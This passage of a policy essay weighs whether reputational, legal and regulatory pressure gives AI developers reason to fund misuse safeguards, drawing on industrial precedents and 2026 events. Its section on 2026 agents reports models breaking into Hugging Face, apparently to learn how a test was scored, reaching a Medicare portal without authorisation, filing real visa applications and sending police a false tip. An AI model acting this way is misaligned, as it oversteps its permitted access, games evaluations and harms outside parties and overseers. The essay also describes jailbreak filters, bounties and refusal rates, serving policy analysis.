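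A famous founder has more of a reputation to lose than most managers. Sam Altman's apology over Tumbler Ridge suggests that he cares what the public thinks, or at least that OpenAI thought staying silent would be worse than apologizing, but sales figures don't measure either concern.

### A pandemic traced to one model

No company has sold a product that helped somebody start a pandemic. The nearest industrial case is perhaps the Bhopal disaster of 1984, which killed thousands of bystanders. Gas escaped from a pesticide plant in India owned by a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker. Its shares lost more than a quarter of their value within about a week, partly because investors expected huge damages. The company settled for $470 million in 1989 and stayed in business, and Dow Chemical bought it in 2001.

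The Bhopal gas leak did not endanger Union Carbide's industrial customers, but a pandemic would kill an AI company's customers along with everybody else. If it killed 1% of humanity and ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users faced the average risk, about nine million of them would die. The distinction between harming customers and harming strangers would be less clear, but it would still matter, because a company that dropped SolarWinds' Orion software made its own network safer, whereas cancelling a ChatGPT subscription would protect nobody from a virus that was already spreading. The surviving customers would have to leave out of anger or principle, perhaps while relying on the model to do the work of sick colleagues.

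Customers would also need to know which company to blame, and investigators might never establish which model the attacker had used. But customers can act on weaker evidence than a court would require. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that had funded research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, came under suspicion early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Although nobody has shown that its work caused the outbreak, the US government cut off its funding in 2024 and barred it from receiving more, citing poor oversight of the research. An organisation that relied mainly on government grants could not easily survive that loss, but an AI company with millions of customers might survive a similar one.

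The public could also blame the wrong developer. Many people call any chatbot ChatGPT, so OpenAI might take the blame for a competitor's model. Or the public might turn against the whole industry, as investors seem to do on a small scale after a data breach. A careful company would then lose nearly as much as the careless one, so it would have less reason to improve its own safeguards but would have to worry about its competitors' safeguards too.

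The earlier lawsuit calculation used an invented 30% chance that investigators would identify both the attacker and the model. With the same chance here, the $100 million safeguard would pay for itself by preventing reputational losses alone if exposure destroyed about a third of the $1.05 trillion that a company like Anthropic would still be worth after the pandemic's economic damage. SolarWinds lost about a third of its value in December 2020, but its customers had just learned that its product was dangerous to them.

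## Would governments punish AI developers after a catastrophe?

Unlike customers who want to punish a careless developer, a government can act without knowing whose model the attacker used, because it can tighten the rules for every developer at once. The resulting fines, bans, audits and delays make up *G* in the formula for expected loss. Managers who expect harsh rules after an attack have a reason to prevent one.

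That fear makes developers more careful only if four things are likely. The public must blame AI as well as the attacker, and lawmakers must act on that blame. The new rules must apply to AI developers, not just to laboratories or power companies. They must also cost the careless developer more than its rivals, because companies can usually pass much of a cost increase on to customers when all their competitors face the same increase.

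The rules would also have to be very expensive for the fear of them alone to justify the $100 million safeguard imagined earlier. That safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point, so the rules that followed a pandemic would have to cost the company $100 billion on average, about a tenth of the $1.05 trillion that a company like Anthropic might still be worth by then. If a pandemic had only a one-in-four chance of leading to rules aimed at AI developers, those rules would have to cost $400 billion.

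Rules that were coming anyway give an AI developer little extra reason to prevent an attack. If lawmakers would have adopted the same rules three years later without an attack, the attack adds only three years of compliance.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and the accident caused no known deaths. Utilities then cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders, according to Brookings (2016), so the accident looks like proof that one failure can ruin an industry.

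Reactor orders had started falling years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, building costs had more than doubled, and the average construction time had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* notes that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

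The Three Mile Island accident still made matters worse for the nuclear industry. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced stricter inspections, safety standards and operator training between 1979 and 1985. These rules probably caused some of the later reactor cancellations, but it is hard to say how many, because utilities were already abandoning reactors that had become too expensive.

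The plant's operator suffered more from losing permission to run a reactor than from its fine. The NRC fined the company $155,000, then the legal maximum, and kept the plant's undamaged reactor closed until October 1985. An AI developer that could not sell its best model for six years would lose almost all of the model's value, because the model would be obsolete long before the ban ended.

Three Mile Island shows that a government can badly hurt a careless company even when nobody dies. But no criminal caused the accident, so the public had no one to blame except the nuclear industry.

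### Who gets the rules when an outsider attacks

Within weeks of the 2001 anthrax letters, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which barred certain people from possessing dangerous pathogens. A 2002 law required laboratories that held these pathogens to register with the government and submit their staff to FBI background checks, even though most of these laboratories had nothing to do with the letters.

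After the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, name a security coordinator and protect their networks. The directives did not apply to the companies whose software the criminals had used or broken into.

Governments can take a long time to regulate a product that criminals have used. The bomb in the 1995 Oklahoma City attack contained ammonium nitrate fertiliser, but Congress did not order rules on who may buy it until 2007. The Department of Homeland Security proposed the rules in 2011 and had not finished them a decade later.

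The newest American rules on biological attacks also do not target AI developers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on ordering synthetic DNA, amid growing concern that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy DNA, RNA and the machines that print them from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check who their customers are, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) for dangerous sequences, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

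The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, and NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about older DNA-printing machines, which the policy leaves out, and about ways of altering a pathogen that need no synthetic DNA. Both spoke to *Science*, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises its article.

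There are good reasons to regulate laboratories, pipeline operators and DNA suppliers, because they control the pathogens, passwords and materials that an attacker needs and can often stop an attack at little expense. Similar reasoning could lead lawmakers to regulate AI developers. Like a DNA supplier, an AI developer sells a useful product to strangers and has to spot the few who intend harm. Lawmakers would have an obvious reason to regulate a model's maker if the police found chat logs in which the model had corrected a terrorist's experiment, but they might only tighten the rules on DNA if the police found no logs.

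### What AI agents did in 2026

No AI-enabled catastrophe has yet tested how governments would respond. The closest precedents are incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside computers while working for their developers. These were not misuse catastrophes, because no criminal was directing the agents.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the breach, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

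A month earlier, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI said it discovered the breach only in August. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the company emailed a government agency's general address on 10 September, and that the message took several more days to reach Australia's cyber security centre.

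*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, and that OpenAI's agents had also hacked government websites.

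A developer should be easier to blame for what its own agents do than for what a terrorist does after deceiving its model. But the agents did little damage, so governments could respond mildly to them and still respond harshly to thousands of deaths.

### How Washington responded

The Trump administration asked for information and promises but had imposed no new binding safety standards on AI developers by early December 2026. On 29 September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

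Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, objects that the accord lets companies decide what their safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), he proposes agreeing in advance on specific warning signs and what each should trigger. For example, evidence that a novice had used AI to solve a laboratory problem that once required an expert would lead to compulsory independent testing. With such an agreement, developers would also know what consequences they would face after a near miss, which they can now only guess.

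The administration sounded tougher in October, when its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must report incidents immediately and repair any damage. The task force's statement named no penalties for companies that fail to comply (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). At its first formal meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

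At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Until it does, the companies have no legal obligation under the accord to meet these dates.

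The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had been investigating AI companies since the summer, and in October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. At about the same time, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged consumer protection violations.

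The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first act of deception, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company later breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. That was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and its share price rose when the news came out. An FTC order would also more readily address what a company told its customers than what a terrorist did with its model.

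The Justice Department's own task force, announced in November, is more relevant to misuse. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal groups and anyone using AI for fraud or other crimes. The founding memo also calls for advice on laws that support AI innovation "without burdensome regulation". After an AI-enabled attack, the task force would probably pursue the attackers first and treat American developers as assets to protect.

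### Congress, the states and Australia

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. But the bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others, while the breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

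Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Senators from both parties were also negotiating a bill that would have required AI companies to take reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By early December, neither the Senate proposal nor the Kill Switch Act had become law.

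The November elections made new laws more likely. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about cyberattacks or pandemics. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

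Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. An override is unlikely in ordinary times, but the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters led Congress to pass laws that would have had little chance a month earlier.

The White House has also opposed state regulation. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). California took the opposite approach in November, publishing recommendations for AI safety laws to fill what it called a federal gap (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*,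 2026).

Australia reacted more strongly than the United States. In October a parliamentary inquiry recommended that the government place independent experts inside AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review. He promised compulsory incident reporting and a regulator that can impose large penalties. The review also proposed a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause.

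OpenAI will probably go unpunished for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law and that police had not opened an investigation. Albanese plans to introduce his bill in 2027, and any penalties are likely to apply only to later incidents. The breach therefore made future carelessness riskier for every developer selling in Australia, but left OpenAI no worse off than the others.

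Australia may have responded more strongly because it has no frontier developer of its own. American politicians have to weigh a penalty against the jobs, tax revenue and lead over China that they hope to get from AI. Australia has less to lose, but its market is much smaller, so a developer could more easily afford to leave it.

### How large are the penalties already in law?

The table compares the largest fines with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $184 million a day, or $68 billion a year.

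| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent in Anthropic's sales |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, or 23 minutes |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill, not law) | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | 16 minutes of each day, or 2.6 hours |

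Illinois's new law, SB 315, relies on the outside audits described earlier.

The state fines are trivial for the largest developers. Even a hundred fines at New York's first-violation rate would cost Anthropic about half a day's sales. The EU's maximum fine, about $2 billion at Anthropic's current revenue, is large enough for a board to discuss but far below the $100 billion needed to justify the safeguard.

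All of these laws punish a company for breaking rules, such as by hiding an incident or ignoring its own safety plan, and not for the catastrophe itself. A developer could be fined for lying about its tests even if no attack took place. After a pandemic, a developer whose model had helped the attacker might owe nothing if it had filed every report and followed its plan. These fines can encourage honesty, but they barely rise with the number of deaths.

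Regulators can do more damage by closing a market than by imposing a fine. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales were in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it nearly $14 billion in revenue, about seven times the largest fine. A similar order in the United States would cost far more, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not given any agency a general power to block AI models.

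### When every company pays for one company's failure

The rules that followed Three Mile Island applied to utilities that had done nothing wrong. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required workable evacuation plans for the area around a plant. The county where the Shoreham nuclear plant stood, on Long Island, decided that nobody could evacuate that part of the island safely. The plant's owner finished building it in the mid-1980s, at a cost of about $6 billion, and ran low-power tests, but later agreed to close it before it had operated commercially.

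Shared punishment weakens each company's motive to be careful. Suppose five AI developers expect a pandemic to bring rules that would cost each of them $20 billion. If one of them adopts the $100 million safeguard, the lower chance of a pandemic reduces its own expected costs by $20 million and the group's by $100 million. That company breaks even only if the other four share the cost of the safeguard, but each would rather let someone else pay. A company might also decide that being careful is pointless because a careless competitor will bring on the rules anyway.

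After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police itself because, as Brookings explains, companies recognised that another serious accident anywhere in the world could put them all out of business. But American nuclear utilities had few foreign competitors and could not move their reactors abroad. American AI developers compete with companies in China and with open-weight models, most of which an American safety body could not inspect. An attack using a foreign model could still lead to new rules for American companies.

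Governments could reduce free-riding by treating careful companies better. HeadTopics reports that under Australia's plan, companies that report incidents promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties. That would give each company a reason to report its own failures, whatever its competitors do.

### When rules help the largest companies

Strict rules can even make a large developer better off. Suppose audits and reports cost $20 million a year, whatever a company's size. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 4% for a developer with $500 million in revenue. If the cost deterred a newcomer that would have taken 1% of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic would keep about $680 million a year in revenue, and *G* could be negative.

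Lawmakers know about this problem. SB 53, the Utah bill and the AI Kill Switch Act all apply their heaviest duties only to companies with at least roughly $500 million in revenue, which protects small start-ups. But a company just above the threshold still bears a much heavier burden relative to its sales than OpenAI does. Certification schemes such as the one in California's SB 813 could also favour large companies if smaller ones cannot afford to qualify.

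DNA suppliers show why a company might sincerely want strict rules. NTI reports that major American suppliers support a law covering the whole market, since they already pay for screening and compete with companies that skip it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees this support as a source of political momentum but also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Both can be true, because a rule that forces careless competitors to screen their orders protects the public as well as the careful companies' profits.

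OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report their agents' breaches. This is weak evidence about whether they fear regulation, because reporting would be a small burden. A ban on releasing new models would hurt them much more, because neither company could easily pay for the computing it has planned without selling better models. A smaller developer with few commitments could wait for the ban to end.

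## What do the developers' misuse safeguards show about their incentives?

Developers already pay for misuse safeguards, which are meant to make attacks less likely by stopping users from getting dangerous help from a model. They filter conversations, check who their customers are, limit who can use certain abilities, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Executives' motives can't be observed directly, but their choice of safeguards can offer evidence, because an executive who fears infection would probably choose different safeguards from one who fears a lawsuit.

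### What each motive predicts

Insiders who feared mainly for their own lives should, on the earlier estimates, pay about eleven times as much for a safeguard against a pandemic as for an equally effective one against a long regional blackout. This should hold at every company, because a pandemic would be about as dangerous to an engineer at xAI as to one at Anthropic.

Developers' fear of lawsuits and blame depends on whether investigators could connect an attack to the company. If this fear motivates safeguards, we would expect them to be strong on models that a developer runs on its own servers and weak on open-weight models, whose use leaves the developer no logs.

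A company that cared only about profit would choose cheap safeguards, or restrictions that let it sell the full version to approved customers. It might also pay for expensive protection against pandemics to preserve the value of its shares, since a severe pandemic could ruin the company.

Stronger safeguards in biology than in cyber don't show whether developers fear for themselves or care about others. Developers who cared about strangers would accept costly safeguards in both fields, even if nobody could trace an attack, but they would also put pandemics first because pandemics can kill far more people.

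| Motive | Safeguards it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fear for one's own life | Stronger against pandemics than against regional cyberattacks, at every company |
| Fear of lawsuits and blame | Strong where an attack could be traced to the company |
| Profit | Cheap, or easy to sell as tiers of access |
| Concern for others | Costly in both fields, whoever might be blamed |

### Biological filters in 2025

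In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter precautions called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its own rules required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic science education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out, because the model had clearly beaten its predecessor on related tests and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before.

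Anthropic's main safeguard uses separate language models to check what the user types and what Claude writes in every conversation, and to block a narrow range of harmful answers. Anthropic trained these filters on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons. They mainly target techniques that reliably get past a model's restrictions, because Anthropic's advisers thought an attacker would need help throughout a long project rather than a single fact. The company also pays outsiders to report such techniques, and exempts some vetted organisations from the filters.

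A thief who copied the model could run it without filters. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Models are very large files, so this limit makes them hard to steal unnoticed.

Anthropic has not given a total cost for these safeguards. It called the filters' computing cost "moderate" and expected them to block legitimate requests only in a narrow range of traffic. In early 2025, its researchers reported that an experimental version added about 24% to the cost of running a model and led it to refuse another 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic says it significantly reduced wrongful refusals before launch.

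By a rough estimate, even efficient filters are expensive for a company of Anthropic's present size. Its costs were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went on answering customers and the filters added 1% to that half, they would cost $350 million a year. That is far more than the $1 million that the insiders' own survival was worth in the earlier example, but less than the $450 million at stake for shareholders, which would justify the filters if they worked as well as the safeguard in that example.

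OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and use a computer. It rated the model's biological capability "High", which means that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence of this and chose the rating as a precaution. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, forbids the company to release a model with a High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

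The rating required OpenAI to add safeguards before launch. A filter picks out conversations about biology, and a slower model then judges whether the answer is safe to show. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, SecureBio tested the system from outside, and OpenAI offered rewards to people who found ways around its biological safeguards. The rating did not keep the product off the market, so the main burdens were the extra computing and the blocking of biologists' questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the company gave its next main model the same rating, so these burdens continued beyond one product.

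Google also tightened its biological precautions in 2025. Hindustan Times reports that test results influenced the companies' decisions, so all three added safeguards before anyone had shown that they were necessary. Fear of a pandemic would explain this, but so would fear of being held liable for ignoring their own test results.

### Anthropic's biological levels in 2026

Anthropic later divided the danger into two levels, CB-1 for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether its Opus 4.7 model had reached CB-1, so it required protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

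Nine biologists and two chemists had tried to get the model to help them. They found it very good at combining published research but weak when a task needed a new approach, and overconfident about whether its plans would work. In June, Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for the more capable Mythos 5.

These safeguards affect honest scientists more than the first filters did. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic's most recent models restrict answers to biological research questions if somebody could misuse those answers. Anthropic also argues that it needs evidence about a customer's account and institution to protect such answers, and that it must keep data to notice misuse. Keeping data may drive away businesses that want no record of their conversations. It is also a strange choice for a company worried only about lawsuits, because the records could help victims prove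 their case.

### Restrictions on hacking

Anthropic gave up possible sales to reduce the danger of cyberattacks, although its policy did not require it to act. In April 2026 it limited access to Mythos Preview because of what the model could do to computer networks. According to Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with reducing hacking ability during training, though its policy still set no formal cyber threshold when it assessed that model. The ASL-3 filters did not address cyberattacks either. Without the steps Anthropic took, these gaps would fit insiders who cared mainly about their own lives.

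On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In tests, Astra took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra its first model rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities.

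According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse more forbidden requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other filters check what gets past these refusals, and OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts that look risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through the Daybreak programme.

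Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the restrictions may also slow or stop customers' work that is unrelated to hacking, including long tasks that a customer has left running. OpenAI expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wants.

OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. If the launch slipped by four weeks, and Astra would have raised OpenAI's sales of about $3.3 billion a month by 10%, the delay cost about $300 million in revenue. That is three times the price of the hypothetical safeguard described earlier. Both the four weeks and the 10% are guesses.

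Only part of that cost was for preventing misuse. OpenAI was also trying to stop Astra from breaking into computers on its own, as its agents had done at Hugging Face. The "significant compute cost" mentioned in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) was for monitoring the model's own unauthorised actions. OpenAI had a strong motive to prevent these because it could hardly blame them on a criminal.

Both developers acted on biology first, then held back some of their models' best abilities because of hacking. The order probably reflects what the models could do more than what insiders feared. No model had finished AISI's simulated attacks before April 2026, so developers had less reason to restrict hacking in 2025. An insider who cared only about survival would still have had little reason to delay Astra, because a regional blackout is unlikely to kill them.

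Profit explains the Astra restrictions better. Cyberattacks can damage a developer's customers and its own systems, the developer can sell approved access to security companies, and calling a model dangerously capable is good advertising. But a company concerned only with sales would not willingly interrupt thousands of harmless tasks unless it thought a scandal would cost more.

### Developers that do less

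The AI Safety Index compares nine companies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, before Astra. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators. The table gives the findings for seven of them, including two of the six subject grades.

| Company and model | Biology | Cyber | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Could not rule out CB-1, so added protection | No formal threshold | C+ | B− |
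| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High | High | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below its warning level | At its warning level | C+ | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Moderate | D+ | C− |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Tested, but no rating | Tested, but no rating | D− | D |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No evaluation reported | No evaluation reported | F | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No evaluation reported | No evaluation reported | F | F |

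The grades depend on what companies disclose as well as what they do, and the panel could not verify the companies' claims. A company might run filters without describing them. The index leaves out Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company that develops some of the strongest open-weight models, so it provides no evidence about Xiaomi's safeguards.

Even so, the companies' safeguards differ too much for fear of death to explain. To an insider, the protection from a safeguard is worth the reduction in the probability of an attack times the physical harm the attack would do to them. In a pandemic, that harm would be roughly the same for insiders at every company. If safeguards differ, the companies must disagree about how much a safeguard would reduce the probability, face different costs, or have some motive besides survival.

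Different beliefs about risk explain Mistral's safeguards fairly well, because its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI. Someone who thinks a pandemic is a tenth as likely would pay a tenth as much to prevent it. Google's ratings may also reflect a different standard rather than less fear. Google checks whether a model gives a significant boost to attackers with low or medium resources, and it concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro's advice was accurate but not complete enough at the critical stages to do so.

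Cost is a bigger obstacle to safeguards for DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish models for others to download. A filter on the developer's server can't block misuse of a copy on someone else's computer, and users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. Withholding the model would be the surest safeguard, but they would have to give up their way of doing business. Their poor grades also fit the prediction about blame.

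xAI is harder to explain. It runs its best models on its own servers, so it could install the same filters as Anthropic and would have logs to worry about. Weak abilities aren't the reason either, because Grok 4.1 scored about as well as other leading models on the biology and cyber tests that xAI reported. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy civilisation, and he supported a strict Californian safety bill in 2024. Yet the panel found no procedure at xAI that tied a dangerous test result to a decision about release. If Musk believes his own warnings, xAI is good evidence that fear of a catastrophe does not guarantee safeguards. A company trying to catch up may simply have put speed first.

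The careful companies also skip inexpensive precautions. None of the nine companies had run a trial with human participants to measure how much its flagship model in the index would help an attacker. An insider afraid for their life would presumably want to know the result. But trials are slow. Hindustan Times notes that four new frontier models with better biological abilities appeared during the six months Active Site took to publish its results.

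### The pledge to pause

The most expensive safeguard is not building the model. Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for narrowing its safety pledge. It argued that if one company paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told Time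 that promises by one company made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing down, but neither offered to go first. Both wanted several well-resourced companies in different countries to slow down at the same time and be able to check on one another.

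Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles Tan's model of a race, in which a player who holds back faces the same disaster if its rival goes ahead. This reasoning might appeal to insiders who fear for their lives, people who care about strangers and think the world is safer with a careful company in the lead, or shareholders who would lose money in a pause. The policy change is therefore weak evidence about which motive led to it. But it does count against Barnett's hope that a personal stake in survival would make each developer slow down without outside pressure.

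Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of the panel, was harsher. On the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he accuses companies of planning to release systems even when that is demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI's conduct that summer is some evidence against such a sweeping claim. The company paused part of its training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run until 28 August and delayed Astra, although no competitor had agreed to wait. But a few weeks' delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach.

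Anthropic also kept its biological filters after it dropped the pledge. A filter might cost a small percentage of its spending, while a long pause could drive away most of its customers. Whatever its motives, the company has been willing to accept the expense of filters but not the potential loss of customers from a pause.

### Telling the motives apart

A company's conduct favours one explanation of its motives over another only if the first makes that conduct more likely. Suppose a company interested only in profit had an 80% chance of restricting Astra's cyber abilities, and one that cared about victims had a 95% chance. Seeing the restrictions would then multiply the odds that the company cares about victims by 95/80, or about 1.2, which is a small change. A pledge that a company keeps at great expense would be more informative.

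Government pressure is another possible explanation, particularly for the cyber safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most powerful model with added safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, OpenAI had good reason to think that releasing an unrestricted model with even stronger hacking abilities would bring another order.

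Legal requirements are a weaker explanation for the biological filters of 2025. Anthropic activated its filters in May and OpenAI in July, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August and before California's governor signed SB 53 in September. The companies could see rules coming, but GovAI notes that both laws were themselves based partly on voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's.

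A company's safeguards reveal more about its incentives when a competitor would serve the customers it refuses. If an attacker can get equally good help elsewhere, the company loses a sale by refusing and its staff are no safer from a pandemic. Fear for their own lives then gives them no reason to refuse, but fear of blame and unwillingness to take part in mass murder still do. Anthropic knows that when Claude refused requests, at least one platform passed them to models with looser safeguards, yet it still restricts biology requests. It may believe that its models would help an attacker more than the alternatives would, and that refusing therefore makes its staff safer. Otherwise, its refusals must come from conscience, law or concern for its reputation.
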